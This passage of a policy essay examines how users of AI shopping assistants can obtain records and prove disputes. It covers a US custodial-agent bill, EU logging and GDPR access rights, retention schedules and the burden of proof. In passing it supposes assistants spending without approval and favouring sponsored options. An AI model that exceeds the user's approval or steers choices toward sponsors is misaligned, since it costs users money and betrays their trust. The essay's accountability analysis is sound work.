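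The bill gives users a right to appoint a "custodial user agent" to act for them on large online platforms. According to a summary from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026), the June draft requires this agent to keep real-time records of what it does for the user and to give the user those records, unless the user has told it to delete them. Biometric Update reports that under the draft no contract, terms of service or user consent could waive the duties. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm that reviewed the introduced bill, says the agent must maintain "real-time auditable records".

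This would fix the user's main weakness, which is that the provider holds most of the evidence. The provider would have to keep the list of contacts that Claire Vo needed, and she would have a right to see it. But the duty covers only actions, so a provider could comply by recording every order and contact while keeping nothing about the restaurants the assistant rejected. The bill also forbids the agent to benefit itself to the user's detriment, but a user would find it hard to prove a breach without a record of the rejected options.

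Davis Wright Tremaine identifies two larger gaps. The bill doesn't allocate losses among consumers, sellers, platforms and providers when an assistant acts without permission. It also assumes that the assistant connects to a platform through an interface built for agents, and doesn't address an assistant that controls the user's browser and acts as the user. Instinct and Muse often work through ordinary websites, where the records are poorest.

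The bill would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) register providers, and the standards agency NIST identify or develop protocols for delegation and for auditing an agent's actions. NIST has already begun related work with a February 2026 concept paper on how organisations can identify AI agents, control what they may do and trace their actions back to a person. The paper sets consumer assistants aside at first and starts with agents used inside organisations, which is easier because one employer can list its agents, control their accounts and require every system to keep logs in the same way. Nobody has that power over an assistant provider, a delivery service and a restaurant together. Solutions designed for use inside organisations may therefore help with signatures and log formats but do little to make a merchant share its records.

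The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically over their lifetime, and the companies that supply or use them must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The high-risk list includes systems for credit scoring, recruitment and access to public benefits, but not assistants that order dinner or book flights. A provider of such an assistant could keep no contact records and still comply with this part of the Act. The Act's right to an explanation of individual decisions also covers only systems on the high-risk list.

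### Getting the records from the companies

Even where no law requires a company to create a record, data protection law may let the user see the records that exist. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask any company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. The company normally has a month to answer and can't charge for the first copy. People in the UK have a similar right. A request to the assistant provider should cover the chat and any tool calls that relate to the user, and a request to A should cover the order and its peanut note.

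The EU's Court of Justice made two rulings on this right in 2023 that would be useful in a dispute about an assistant. In a case about the Austrian postal service, it ruled that people can learn the names of the companies that received their data, unless the sender can't identify them or the request is manifestly excessive. The assistant provider would therefore have to name A and the map service that received the user's home address. It might not have to name restaurant site C if the assistant only read a menu there and sent nothing about the user. In the other case, the court ruled that a Finnish bank's customer could learn from the bank's logs when and why staff had looked at his data, but not normally which employees had.

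Neither ruling requires a company to create a log. If the provider never recorded the map service, it may truthfully say that it has nothing to disclose.

### Whether the Dun & Bradstreet ruling covers a purchase

The GDPR also gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice explained what this means in Dun & Bradstreet Austria on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract that cost €10 a month because an automated credit check rated the customer a poor risk. The court ruled that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit company had actually applied to their data. Explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but providing a complex formula would not. If a company claims that the information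 is a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the customer's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

That kind of explanation is similar to rerunning the decision with one detail changed, and a written reason from the assistant might not be enough. But the ruling concerns decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It is uncertain whether an assistant's purchase meets that description.

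A user could argue that a purchase creates a contract and so has a legal effect. The assistant may also have based its choice on a profile, such as one showing that the user spends freely on food. The provider would reply that it decided nothing about the user and only carried out their task, and that if the user approved the $91 on a screen, a person took part in the decision. The provider's argument is probably stronger for a dinner the user approved. The user's argument becomes stronger if the assistant bought a costly trip alone, and stronger still if a service refused the user or raised the price because of an automated score.

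Even a successful claim might not address the diner's complaint. The court referred to changes in *personal data*, and the "sponsored" label isn't personal data about the diner. An explanation could therefore cover the diner's taste for Thai food and leave out the advertisement.

### State privacy laws and the courts

About 20 US states have general privacy laws that give people a right of access to their data. California's is among the strongest. A company it covers normally has 45 days to answer a request and can extend this once. The answer must include the conclusions the company has drawn about the user, such as "prefers fast delivery", as well as the data the user typed. California's rules on automated decisions probably do not cover an ordinary purchase, because they concern matters such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Some of the payment company's records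 may also be exempt from state privacy law, because federal law covers much financial data separately.

A lawsuit can obtain more records than a privacy request. In US civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and can subpoena third parties. A company that expects a lawsuit must preserve the evidence, and a court can penalise it for destroying records. A user with a serious loss therefore has good reason to write to the provider early, identify the task and ask it to keep the search results, screenshots and model version.

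Almost nobody will sue to get records over a $15 fee dispute. Small claims courts are cheap but usually allow little or no document exchange, and many online services require arbitration and prohibit class actions. Participants at the bankers' symposium doubted that many consumers would bring small claims against providers under these conditions. One suggested borrowing from US credit reporting law, under which a consumer can dispute an entry and the companies involved have to investigate it. A similar rule for assistants could give users the data behind a choice without a lawsuit. The paper notes that such procedures can be slow, and that providers would object to disclosing how their systems work.

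In the EU, a new product liability directive covers software and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the maker refuses. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss. It could help someone who had an allergic reaction after their assistant dropped the peanut instruction, but it wouldn't cover the late delivery or the higher price.

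### Keeping evidence without keeping everything

A provider that saved everything needed to explain its assistant's choices would hold an intimate record of its users. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) notes that assistants can ask for login credentials, financial records, health information and messages. A log of a year's errands could reveal a clinic visit, a religious holiday and a separation. The provider's employees, a hacker or the other side in a lawsuit might read it.

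The GDPR requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need for their purpose and to keep it no longer than necessary. Companies can still keep records for disputes, since settling complaints is a legitimate purpose and they can refuse to erase data they need for a legal claim, but keeping everything just in case is a poor policy under these rules.

A court can override a company's deletion policy during litigation. In May 2025 a US court hearing The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats deleted by users, who were not parties to the case. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended that September. Courts could issue similar orders for any large store of assistants' records.

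A better approach is to keep different records for different periods, and to start each period when the meal arrives or the guest checks out, not when the assistant places the order. A reasonable schedule might be:

| Record | How long to keep it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Approval, final terms, order number | Until legal claims expire (generally six years for a contract in England) | Small, and decides most claims |
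| List of services contacted | Six months | Matches the AI Act's minimum for high-risk systems |
| Options received and rules applied | 120 days | Long enough for most card disputes |
| Screenshots, full pages, complete model input | 30 days, or until a complaint ends | The most revealing, and needed only for reruns |

The 30-day period would make some reruns impossible. That seems acceptable, because few complaints need a rerun, and a user who complains in time can stop the deletion.

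Giving users their own receipts would further reduce the conflict between keeping evidence and protecting privacy. After each task, the provider could send the user a signed file containing the instruction, the services contacted, the options and the final terms, and keep only a hash of the file. The provider could then delete the details, and the user could still prove them. If the file had a public-key signature, the user could do this without the provider's help. The user could also show a bank the price without revealing the other details.

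Having users keep their own receipts doesn't work for everyone. People lose files, and a receipt on a shared family computer could expose a medical appointment. The provider also writes the receipt, so it could leave the map service out of it just as easily as out of a log. Users should be able to choose between holding the receipt themselves and having an independent company store it.

### Who should have to prove what happened

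Zhao could mark a claim "undecidable" when the only log that would settle it was lost. A court or a bank must still decide for one side, so the burden of proof determines who loses when a record is missing.

The burden of proof could fall on the assistant provider because it designed the assistant, chose what to log and can usually produce the user's words and the tool calls easily. It can also spread the cost of mistakes across all its users, and it would have a reason to keep good records if missing ones counted against it. But a provider can't prove what happened inside A or the restaurant. It might also log far more than privacy allows, or ask for so many approvals that the assistant saves no time. Some users would also deny orders they had made.

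Merchants control prices, fees and cancellation terms, and they profit from the sale, so it makes sense for them to prove what they offered and delivered. It makes much less sense to expect them to prove what the user wanted, because a merchant that received a valid order has usually never seen the user's chat with the assistant, and a small restaurant has no way to obtain it. Goodwin expects large merchants to pass the risk to the assistant's provider by contract, which small ones can rarely do. If merchants carried the whole burden, more of them would have reason to refuse assistants, as United and Amazon have.

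Making the user prove how the assistant chose would defeat nearly every complaint about sponsored results, including the justified ones, because the user often has only a chat, a confirmation and a bank statement. The argument for leaving the burden of proof on the user is that only the user knows what they meant, and that people who use an assistant accept some risk for convenience. A user who approved "$91 including fees" shouldn't get a refund by saying later that they hadn't read it.

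Dividing the burden of proof according to the records each party should keep is fairer than placing it all on one party. The user would show the instruction and the loss. The provider would have to prove the user's approval and account for what the assistant did between the instruction and the order. The merchant would prove the terms it showed and the delivery. If a party failed to produce a record it should have kept, the bank or court would assume the record supported the other side, unless the user had asked for it to be deleted.

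In the dinner order, A could prove the peanut note and the delivery time it quoted, and would be responsible for the 35-minute delay. The provider has no record that the user approved $91, so it would be responsible for the disputed $15 in fees. If the user complained that the assistant favoured sponsors, the provider would also have to produce A's list and the prompt. An auditor could run the tests if the provider had kept both. If it had deleted them early, the user would win without proving what the model would have done.
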